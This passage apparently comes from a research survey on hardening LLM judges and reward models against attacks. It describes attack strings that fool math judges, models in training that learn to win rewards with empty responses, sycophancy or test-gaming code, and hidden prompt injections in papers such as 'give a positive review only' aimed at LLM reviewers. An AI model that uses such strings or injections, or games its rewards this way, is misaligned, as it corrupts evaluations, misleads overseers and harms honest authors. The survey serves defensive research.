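The comparison between naive and class-balanced sampling is the best evidence that the variety of attacks matters more than the number of examples. Both used the same 265 strings and the same number of examples, and differed only in the proportion from each class. The rare classes matter because the held-out set contains attacks that work in the same way. A judge has probably learned little about such an attack after 25 examples, while further examples of the common attacks add almost nothing. The ten master keys,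 which are varied, also protected Omni-Judge better than 265 strings that mostly belonged to two classes.

Variety alone is not enough, though, as the last two rows show. One automatic method grouped strings that flipped the same verdicts. It put almost all of them in one group and most of the rest in groups of one, so training kept repeating a few odd strings. The other method grouped strings by wording, which scattered the chat-markup attacks over several groups. Li and colleagues conclude that the groups have to reflect how an attack works.

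That may explain why these methods failed to help, but not why they made the judge much worse than it was without training. The YES examples are all short responses, which may be the cause, though no one has tested this. A judge could fit the training data well by learning to recognise particular attack strings and accept other short responses, but it would then fail on anything new.

### How many strings to train on

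Li and colleagues also varied $K$, the number of different strings in Omni-Judge's training set. They kept the rest of the recipe the same, so with five strings, each appeared hundreds of times.

| Number of training strings (K) | FPR on held-out strings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 3.99% |
| 20 | 12.50% |
| 50 | 99.92% |

Training on five strings seems to give the best judge, but its TPR was 83.5%, so it rejected about one correct answer in six. Some of its apparent robustness therefore came from outputting NO more often.

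The result for 50 strings is harder to explain. The judge trained on them accepted nearly every wrong answer under attack, while the judge trained on all 265 strings with class balancing had an FPR of 10%. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the Llama strings, which are mostly ordinary fragments and chat markup. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same two classes make up 87% of the full pool, and naive training on that pool gave an FPR of 32%. When they repeated the sweep on Multi-sub RM, the FPR stayed between 0.5% and 1% at every value of $K$. The failure may therefore be specific to Omni-Judge, and repeating the training with other selections of 50 strings would show whether it was partly bad luck.

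The TPR figures are also open to some doubt. Apart from the five-string judge, the hardened judges for which Li and colleagues give a TPR accepted close to 100% of correct answers. But these correct answers appear to be the reference answers themselves, which are the easiest to accept. Correct answers in an unfamiliar form, or at the end of a long solution, would better test whether hardening has made a judge too strict.

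### The hardened judge as a source of rewards

For the training test, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on MATH problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did ten runs with the original judge and ten with the naively hardened one. Each run had its own random seed and produced 8,000 responses. They counted a response as a false positive if the judge rewarded it but a separate check could not find the reference answer in it.

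The mean number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. A few very bad runs inflate the 655, but the median also fell, from 168 to 40. Li and colleagues define a collapse as a run with more than 200 false positives. Five of the ten runs with the original judge collapsed, compared with none of the runs with the hardened judge. On GSM8K, collapses fell from three in ten runs to none.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting empty responses. Over the 20 runs with the original judge on both datasets, 11,594 of the 13,190 false positives were responses with no text. The hardened judge accepted only 74 of these. In one run with the original judge, the model wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps, but by step 170 it was writing nothing. The test therefore mainly shows that hardening fixed a weakness that Master-RM's training also targets.

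Stranger strings did appear without anyone planting them. With the original judge, the model produced 33 responses on MATH that imitated chat markup, and more than 200 on GSM8K that resembled a standard instruction to a chatbot. This supports the idea that models in training can produce the kind of string the search finds on their own. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar collapse in an unrelated experiment, where a model learned to fool a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with surplus brackets and HTML tags.

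The only evidence for class balancing comes from tests with fixed strings, as the hardened judge in these runs had received only naive training. Li and colleagues tried to compare the original, naive and class-balanced versions of Omni-Judge as sources of rewards. But the small model never wrote the chat markup that fools Omni-Judge, so even the original version caused no collapse and hardening had nothing to improve.

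General-Verifier failed in the opposite way. The discovered strings fooled it on less than 4% of questions in every dataset, which made it look like one of the safest judges. Yet all five training runs that used it collapsed, and about half of all responses were false positives. When a response contained no answer, General-Verifier often supplied one in its own written reasoning and then approved the response.

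Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation for cases like Omni-Judge. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step and $\hat{p}$ is how often the model writes the pattern before training starts. With 256 responses per step, a string that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model writes once in 10,000 responses produces about 0.02 undeserved rewards per step. A string that the judge accepts only 20% of the time but the model writes in 5% of responses produces about 2.6, so it is more dangerous despite its much lower FPR.

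Lyu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 runs with seven judges. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. The researchers first had to train the model to write such patterns occasionally to get enough exploitation to study, so the runs don't show how often the problem arises naturally.

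They also simulated a patch by making the judge reject one pattern outright. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern the model had originally exploited first, the model exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later. A defence that covers only known strings may therefore delay exploitation only briefly. Newer judges can still be vulnerable. Qwen3.6-35B, from 2026, rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted a single symbol as the correct answer on 85% of problems, whereas Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems.

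### Searching again after hardening

Li and colleagues ran two more tests to see whether hardening lasts. In the first, they repeated the search on two of the general-purpose models with a different random seed and kept the 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. These strings were not in the hardened judges' training data.

| Hardened judge | FPR on original held-out strings | FPR on newly found strings |
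|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, naive | 32.25% | 31.00% |
| Omni-Judge, class-balanced | 10.00% | 12.25% |
| Multi-sub RM, naive | 0.50% | 8.75% |
| Qwen3-30B, naive | 0.42% | 10.25% |

Class balancing kept its advantage on Omni-Judge with the new set of strings, but the rates of the two Qwen judges were no longer near zero. Some increase was likely because the new set is much larger than the old one. Qwen3-30B's earlier rate of 0.42% is best read as the result for one particular set of strings, although its new rate of 10.25% is still far below the original judge's 98%.

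In the second test, Li and colleagues targeted the hardened judges directly. They sampled short responses from each judge's own output and checked whether the judge accepted them. Omni-Judge accepted none of 50 wrong responses, and Qwen3-30B accepted none of 807. Multi-sub RM accepted 18 of 685, one of which was correct.

AdvJudge-Zero describes this as an adaptive attack, but it is a weak one. In an earlier search on the original Omni-Judge, 491 of the 526 strings contained a correct answer to one of the test questions, and each of the other 35 flipped only one verdict. A judge that has to write a response tends to write a plausible answer rather than the odd markup that general-purpose models produce. Zero successes with strings from this source are therefore weak evidence that the hardened judge would resist an attacker who deliberately optimises against it.

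Of the 18 responses that Multi-sub RM accepted, 15 imitated the part of the prompt that contains the reference answer, so that the judge compared the response with a false reference. Ten handwritten attacks of this type also fooled General-Verifier on 32% of MATH questions. Li and colleagues did not design their training to stop these attacks. They recommend dealing with them outside the judge, for example by cleaning the input.

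### Filtering compared with training

To find out how much an input filter could achieve, Li and colleagues removed from the held-out set every string that contained chat markup, a role label, an answer heading or a verdict word. They then tested the original judges on the remaining strings. Omni-Judge's FPR fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, while Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%.

For Omni-Judge, filtering out suspicious strings worked better than the best training recipe. For Qwen3-30B, filtering barely helped, while naive training worked very well. A single ordinary English word, of the kind that opens a chatbot's reply, flipped between 50% and 87% of Qwen3-30B's verdicts, depending on the dataset. A filter can't block such words without also blocking honest solutions.

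The result for Omni-Judge is also a best case, because the filter removed strings containing common words such as "answer" and "yes", which appear in many correct solutions. A more practical filter, which strips chat markup and tidies the spacing, left Qwen3-30B's FPR at about 96–97%. Li and colleagues do not report testing that filter on Omni-Judge, where it would have had the best chance of working.

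## SafeReview: training a paper reviewer against a learning attacker

Li and colleagues searched for attack strings and trained judges on them once. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a cycle. An attacker model learns to fool the judge, the judge trains on the attacks, and the attacker then learns to fool the retrained judge. The judge is an LLM that reviews scientific papers, so it has no reference answer to compare a submission with.

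### Hidden instructions in submitted papers

Some authors already try to manipulate LLM reviewers. Reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) with hidden instructions such as "give a positive review only", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The text was white or tiny so that human readers would miss it. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, also used hidden prompts, to catch reviewers who rely on an LLM, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Those prompts make an LLM use telltale phrases, so the check would not work on a model that had learned to ignore all hidden instructions.

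To measure the vulnerability, Xin and colleagues took 100 random papers submitted to ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference, and inserted sentences telling the reviewer to ignore the paper's weaknesses and raise its score. Scores range from 1 to 10.

| Reviewer | Average rating, clean | Average rating, attacked | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 4.23 | 8.49 | 4.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.55 | 7.01 | 1.46 |
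| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.76 | 8.17 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.68 | 7.28 | 0.60 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 5.38 | 5.69 | 0.31 |
| Average | 5.72 | 7.33 | 1.61 |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the total rise, and without it the average rise is 0.95. *DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most resistant model, DeepReviewer-14B, and had already published the same scores. The 14-billion-parameter model simulates four reviewers and checks their criticisms against the submitted paper. Zhu and colleagues credit this staged reasoning for its resistance, but they also trained the model on thousands of real reviews, which could explain the result just as well. Xin and colleagues chose to harden this model.

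### The training loop

Each round begins with the attacker, the small model Qwen3-4B. It reads a paper and writes 8 to 12 sentences meant to steer the reviewer towards praise. The reviewer rates the paper with and without these sentences, and the attacker's reward is the rise in the rating:

$$r = s_{\text{attacked}} - s_{\text{clean}}$$

Each $s$ is the average of the four simulated reviewers' ratings. The attacker writes eight passages for every paper and trains on their rewards using GRPO.

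The updated attacker then writes a fresh passage for each training paper, and the reviewer trains on the results by DPO. The input is the attacked paper $p'$. The preferred answer $y^+$ is the review that the model wrote of the clean paper, and the rejected answer $y^-$ is the one it wrote of the attacked paper. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid p')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid p')} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid p')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid p')}\right]\right)$$

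Here $\pi_\theta$ is the reviewer in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the round, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the reviewer becomes more likely than the frozen copy to produce the clean review and less likely to produce the attacked one. The constant $\beta$, here 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes.

Suppose the reviewer gives a clean paper 4.5 and recommends rejection (all scores here are invented). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the attacker writes four passages instead of eight, which produce ratings of 4.5, 5.0, 6.0 and 6.5. The rewards are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, with an average of 1.0, so training makes the last two passages more likely and the first two less likely. The updated attacker then writes a new passage that gets the paper a 6.5 and a recommendation to accept. The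 DPO pair trains the reviewer to prefer the 4.5 review to the 6.5 review when it sees this attacked paper. At the start of the round, both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the 4.5 review by 5 and lowers that of the 6.5 review by 15, the difference between the log ratios is 20 and the loss falls to 0.13.

Xin and colleagues ran three rounds, each taking about 14 GPU-hours for the attacker and two for the reviewer. They left warnings about injections out of the reviewer's training prompt so that the resistance would have to come from its weights.

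### Results against three attackers

The training set was 500 papers from NeurIPS 2024, half of them accepted. The test set was the 1,286 ICLR papers that Zhu and colleagues had set aside. Xin and colleagues describe them all as 2024 submissions, but Zhu and colleagues count 634 of them as 2025 submissions. The test used attackers based on Qwen3-4B, the larger Qwen3-8B, and Llama 3.2 3B, which is from a different model family.

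The comparison includes a static version of the defence, trained once, on first-round attacks only. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the reviewer's ordering of the papers matches the ordering by human scores, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The false acceptance rate is the share of papers rejected by the conference that the model accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of papers accepted by the conference that the model rejects. Both include mistakes the model would make without an attack, so the false acceptance rate is not comparable with the FPRs of Master-RM or Omni-Judge.

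| Attacker | Reviewer | Rank correlation | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended | 0.365 | 63.7% | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| None | SafeReview | 0.391 | – | 29.5% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Undefended | 0.354 | 60.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Static DPO | 0.343 | 60.6% | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | SafeReview | 0.409 | 62.1% | 38.2% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Undefended | 0.339 | 59.4% | 56.4% | 14.7% |
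| Qwen3-8B | Static DPO | 0.349 | 60.4% | 46.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeReview | 0.396 | 61.7% | 45.3% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Undefended | 0.359 | 63.0% | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Static DPO | 0.343 | 63.9% | 40.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SafeReview | 0.392 | 64.0% | 37.0% | 34.4% |

SafeReview prevents about half of the false acceptances that attacks add. The Qwen3-4B attacker raises the undefended reviewer's false acceptance rate by 18 percentage points, but SafeReview's by only 9. For the other two attackers, the increase is about 40% smaller with SafeReview. This is a real improvement, but SafeReview's rate is still far above the near-zero rates of judges that can check a reference answer.

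The conferences rejected 62.5% of the test papers, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would be 62.5% accurate, about the same as SafeReview.

The attacks hardly reduce the undefended reviewer's rank correlation, the measure that Xin and colleagues emphasise. This is probably because the test attacks every paper, and if all the scores rise by similar amounts, the papers' order stays mostly unchanged. At a real conference, only some authors would cheat, and they would move ahead of the honest ones. The test provides little evidence about this harm, which matters most to honest authors.

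Xin and colleagues set the acceptance cut-off so that the top third of papers should pass in each condition, but the error rates imply that between 39% and 67% passed. Ties are a likely cause. In 140 papers where the defence succeeded, the attack had made the four simulated reviewers almost unanimous, usually at a rating of 6, the lowest that counts as acceptance.

The Qwen attack also worked on commercial models it hadn't been trained against. On 300 papers, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's average rating rose from 5.24 to 7.41, and its false acceptances rose from 20% to 84%. GPT-5.4 was harder to fool, with false acceptances rising from 33% to 52%. Operators usually can't retrain such models this way, so SafeReview's method doesn't directly help them.

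Two simpler defences also reduced false acceptances. Adding a warning about injections to the prompt cut the undefended reviewer's rate from 48.3% to 43.6%, nearly half of SafeReview's improvement, without any training. Prompt Guard 2, a small separate detector, cut it to 10.6% but had a false rejection rate of 88.1%, which Xin and colleagues call over-blocking. But every paper in the test contained an attack, so most of those rejections were correct detections. Only a test on clean papers could show whether the detector wrongly blocks them.

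### How much the moving attacker contributed

Xin and colleagues conclude that training against a learning attacker is better than training on a fixed set of attacks. SafeReview beats the static version on rank correlation by 0.05 to 0.07 against all three attackers. False acceptances differ by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, or roughly 10 to 29 of the 800 or so rejected papers. False rejections fell for the two Qwen attackers but rose by 4 points for the Llama attacker.

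Even this modest advantage may come from extra training rather than from the changing attacker, since SafeReview had three rounds of training and the static version had one. A fairer control would get three rounds of training on the first attacker's passages, which would separate the two effects.

Xin and colleagues chose 30 training steps per round after comparing the defence's results at 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps. Rank correlation was below 0.37 at 10 and 20 steps, peaked at 0.409 at 30 and fell to 0.390 at 40. The main results report the same 0.409, so they seem to have chosen the number of steps using the test data, which would inflate SafeReview's results. An appendix gives the undefended reviewer's correlation under the strongest attack as 0.414, not 0.354. If that figure refers to the same papers and attacker, SafeReview ranks papers no better than the undefended model.

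The comparison with SecAlign, an earlier method that uses preference training against prompt injection, adds nothing because its figures for false acceptances and rank correlation are identical to those for static DPO.

The most important missing test is an attacker trained against the final reviewer. In each round, the attacker trains first, against the reviewer from the previous round. The third attacker therefore trained against the second-round reviewer, and its attacks then became training data for the final reviewer. SafeReview did not train a fourth attacker, although this would have taken only about 14 GPU-hours. The Qwen3-8B and Llama attackers are useful held-out tests, but there is no indication that they were trained against the final reviewer.

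SafeReview was still vulnerable to the attacks it faced. Depending on paper quality, the iteratively trained Qwen attacker raised SafeReview's ratings by 0.09 to 0.24 points and changed the decision on 17% to 30% of papers. Borderline rejections were the most affected. For comparison, the Qwen3-4B attacker raised the undefended reviewer's average rating by 0.22 points in the main test, although the two attackers may not be equally strong.

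### Clean papers and confident writing

Hardening did not make the reviewer stricter with clean papers. False rejections fell from 45.9% to 36.7%, and false acceptances barely changed. Ratings varied somewhat more across repeated reviews of the same paper, with the variance rising from 0.24 to 0.30.

It is less clear whether SafeReview treats confident writing fairly, since a model that learns to resist persuasion might mark down authors who state good results firmly. Xin and colleagues argue that this didn't happen. They reason that accepted papers tend to use more assertive language, and SafeReview's ranking improved most on those. Under attack, rank correlation rose from 0.013 to 0.154 among accepted papers and from 0.346 to 0.387 among rejected ones.

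This evidence is indirect because nobody measured how confidently the papers were written, and a reviewer could rank accepted papers better while still rating all of them too low. SafeReview gave attacked accepted papers an average rating of 5.58, further below the human average of 6.46 than the undefended reviewer's 5.83. A direct test would be to rewrite the same clean papers in a firmer and a more cautious tone and compare the ratings.

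### A target that copies the clean verdict

The DPO pairs train the reviewer to give the same verdict with and without the attack, whether or not that verdict is right. If human reviewers had given the paper in the invented example a 6.5, the pair would still train the model to rate it 4.5. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that they aim for consistency under attack, not better reviews.

This approach needs no human labels. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies the same principle to chat models, which learn to answer a prompt with a misleading cue as they would without it. The model generates its own target answers from the clean prompts. This works well for jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, because the model normally refuses the plain request, as *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) points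 out. Copying the clean answer is then nearly always correct.

A paper reviewer's clean verdict is a much worse target. The undefended model rejects 46% of the papers that the conferences accepted and accepts 30% of those they rejected. A defended model that always matched these clean verdicts would repeat all of these errors.

SafeReview's better ranking of clean papers is surprising, since consistency alone gives no reason to expect it. According to an appendix, Xin and colleagues also used the conference's real decisions to construct the training pairs, so the model may have learned something about which papers deserve acceptance. About half of SafeReview's average gain in rank correlation over the undefended reviewer also appears on clean papers, so that half can't be due to resisting attacks.

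### Other judges trained against a learning attacker

The closest earlier experiment is on student essays. In *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) improved two prompts in turn, one that writes attacks on an LLM grader and one that detects them, without changing any model's weights. They developed the prompts on 50 GPT-written essays and tested detection on 143 manipulated essays that students had submitted to a university course, along with 100 honest ones.

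The final prompt detected 84% of the attacks and cleared 89% of the honest essays, while a handwritten prompt detected 64% and cleared 91%. When Liu and colleagues kept the attacks fixed, the detection prompt overfitted to them and caught fewer of the students' attacks. This is better evidence for training against a changing attacker than SafeReview provides, because the test attacks came from people rather than from the attacker used in training. But the students' attacks had all evaded the course's own defence, which probably put the handwritten prompt, adapted from that defence, at a disadvantage. The final prompt also depends heavily on the model that runs it, detecting 98% of attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 15% with GPT-4.1 nano.

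Training against an attacker that keeps learning can also make a judge worse. In *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a generator changes a correct step in a mathematical solution into a subtly wrong one, and a critic has to detect the error. One round of training raised the critic's accuracy on a benchmark of human-labelled steps from 70.8% to 76.8%. For the second round, Chen and colleagues first matched the new generator against the new critic, much as SafeReview does. The generator won only 13% of the time, and the critic trained on those games fell to 72.0%. When they matched the new generator against the original critic instead, it won 33% of the time, and the resulting critic reached 77.7%. Most of the benefit came from the first round, and further rounds apparently help only if the attacker is about as strong as the judge.

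Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a similar step-by-step judge on errors from current and past versions of the generator, so that it doesn't forget the older ones. SafeReview trains on only the latest attacks in each round, and Xin and colleagues do not report whether the final reviewer still resists the first attacker. Juneja and colleagues used their judge to pick good steps while other models solved problems, and report that it raised those models' accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the best rival judge, though an equal-weight average of the scores they list gives about 2.3. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with the judge as a source of rewards solved 86.8% of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 83.0% for one trained with the rival judge.

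The generators in these two experiments write real mistakes, so the results concern difficult errors more than manipulation. But the experiments avoid SafeReview's problem with the training target, because the correct label comes from outside the judge. Chen and colleagues count a step as wrong if a solver that usually succeeds from the original step never succeeds from the altered one. Juneja and colleagues compare each step with a reference solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that judges that evolve using only their own signals often fail to become reliable, and that they need outside human preference data. Paper reviewing has no solver or reference solution, but past decisions and human scores could supply part of the target.

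When a judge supplies rewards, the model in training is a learning attacker. *Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one that developers update during training. With the fixed reward model, rewards rose to nearly the maximum around step 120 while accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 58% to below 52%. Accuracy reached 58.05% without a collapse when the reward model was updated. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) updates the judge's instructions rather than its weights. A second model looks for new exploits in the responses that training is reinforcing and adds them to a list of behaviours for the judge to penalise.

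## Adversarial training of reward models that output scores

SafeReview's judge writes a full review before it gives a rating, but many reward models return only a number for each response. Developers use these models to train chat models on human preferences, where there is usually no reference answer to check against. Several teams have hardened such reward models against attacks, and one has found an alternative that needs fewer resources than training.

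### A number instead of a verdict

A scoring reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which would choose the next word, developers have replaced with a reward head. The head is a list of weights $w$ that turns the model's final internal vector $h$ into a score:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $b$ is a constant. The training data are pairs of responses in which people have marked one, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_l$. Training minimises

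$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the better response scores 2 points higher than the worse one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so there is no natural cut-off for calculating a false positive rate. Researchers instead count an attack as successful if the reward model scores a worse response above a better one.

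A score also gives the model being trained more detailed feedback than a yes/no reward. A yes/no reward changes only when the verdict flips, so the model has to find by chance a string that flips it. A score can rise by 0.1 because the tone is slightly more confident, and training reinforces that small change and then further ones.

Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty for drift from the starting model, measured by KL divergence (how much the two models' output probabilities differ). With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal result of training is

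$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model scores a bad response 0.2 too high. Training then makes that response $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as it should be. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this matters for testing, because two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different models. Training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

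### Adv-RM: finding bad responses with high scores

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train an attacker to find such overrated responses. Their method, Adv-RM, has to distinguish fluent answers that are overrated from those that score highly because they are good, and asking people to check each one would be expensive. The yes/no experiments avoided this problem because an empty response is wrong by definition.

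Adv-RM uses a second reward model in their place. The attacker starts as Llama 3.1 8B and learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T(x) \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is the score from the target reward model and $r_2$ is the score from the other one. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the starting model's responses to the prompt get from the target. The constant $C$ is large enough to make any response below the threshold a failure.

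For example, with $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and invented scores, a response that scores 1.0 on the target and −1.5 on the second model gives the attacker a reward of 16. A response that scores 1.5 on the target and 1.2 on the second model gives −10.5, and one that scores −0.5 on the target, below the threshold, gives −25.5. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that score high on the target and low on the second model.

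Disagreement between reward models is generally a poor guide to quality. In a simulation where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, disagreement had a correlation with quality of only −0.05 for ordinary responses, but −0.70 for the attacker's responses. Adv-RM therefore keeps only responses on which the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above normal.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the attacker on three leading reward models. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced each response, judged 50 pairs per method, and two language models judged 128. The figures show how often each judge agreed that the higher-scoring response was worse.

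| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The reward models had different weaknesses. One overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another tolerated gibberish inside a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. The 24% in the last column probably reflects the judge more than the attack, since people were not fooled by most of the same attacker's responses.

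### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues harden a reward model by pairing each adversarial response with an ordinary one that scored above average, and labelling the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeds.

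Using more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the final chat model worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacks being too similar. This fits the AdvJudge-Zero results, where the variety of examples mattered more than their number.

The attacker's failure after two rounds is weak evidence of robustness, because the reward model was trained on that attacker's output. The more convincing test used the hardened reward model to train a chat model to get high scores, without any bonus for disagreement. The chat model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as it did with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation, its best result was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that quality didn't fall later. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose slightly from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adversarial training took 672 GPU-hours in total, compared with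 224 for ordinary training.

Adv-RM can't find a mistake that both reward models make. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM on two possible mistakes of this kind, rewarding sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and rewarding code that games its tests instead of solving the problem. They also retrained a reward model on attacks from their own attacker, and built a separate auditor that uses the reward model's internal vector to reduce suspicious rewards. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

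| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Gamed code | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Retrained on the new attacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Original reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

Adv-RM removed more than half of the added sycophancy but well under half of the added test-gaming. Better attacks helped a little. The auditor, an external defence, helped more than retraining on attacks from the same attacker, and it barely reduced helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues designed the auditor, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune the rival defences, but its advantage on gamed code is large.

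*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches with less computation by steering a model's choice of words towards a reward model's failures. It reports that using only 5% of examples in this way improves robustness, but does not claim that the resulting model withstands every kind of rewording.

### Which training helps against which attack

Adv-RM trains against one kind of attacker. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares several kinds of training and attack on reward models and on retrievers and rerankers, two types of search-engine model that also score text.

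Three of the attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the better one. One makes random character and word changes, another swaps words by following the reward model's gradient, and the third makes plausible word swaps suggested by another language model. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the better response and succeeds if the score goes up at all.

Most of the training methods add a penalty to the usual loss:

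$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} + c \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x, y') - r(x, y)\big)^2$$

Here $y'$ is an altered copy of the response $y$, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The altered copy may score lower than the original but not higher. SafeReview also used the judge's clean output as a target, which risked preserving the judge's errors, but in this method the human preferences in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}$ continue to correct the reward model during the same training.

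Embedding training instead alters the numerical representation of the words, as Xhonneux and colleagues did for chat models. Paraphrase training teaches the model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium training strength. The numbers in brackets are the average number of edits an attack needed, with a failed attack counted as 512.

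| Training | Random edits | Gradient swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Random edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Embedding changes | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
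| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training against one kind of edit gave some protection against the other kinds, but only training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated insertion attacks. The divide between edits and insertions was sharper for rerankers, where training on insertions cut the success rate of insertion attacks from 21.1% to 0.2% but made the model slightly easier to fool with edits.

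The combined training was best or tied for best against three of the four attacks, with little change in accuracy. Plausible swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, although they needed more edits. This matters because plausible swaps don't require access to the reward model's weights and often leave the text readable.

The case for combining methods is weaker than the table suggests, because the strength of the training also affects the results. With a much heavier penalty, training on gradient swaps alone cut the success rates of the three editing attacks to 30.3%, 42.0% and 89.7%, well below the rates for the combined model, at almost the same accuracy. It did less against inserted sentences, which still succeeded 1.04% of the time. Tamber and colleagues report attack results for the combined model only at medium strength, so it isn't clear which approach is better at high strength.

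They also show that a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. A small search fooled a hardened retriever only 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the original. When the search could try more edits and more alternatives at each step, it fooled the hardened model 78% of the time. Hardening still made attacks more difficult, but the 9% rate was mostly due to the limits of the small search.

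### Effects on the model in training

Tamber and colleagues then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model drifted less from its starting point when trained with a hardened reward model, and least with the most strongly hardened one. Gemini 3 Flash judged responses from a model trained with a hardened reward model against responses from one trained with the ordinary reward model. The hardened version won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% with a weak drift penalty, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% with a stronger one. The rest were ties.

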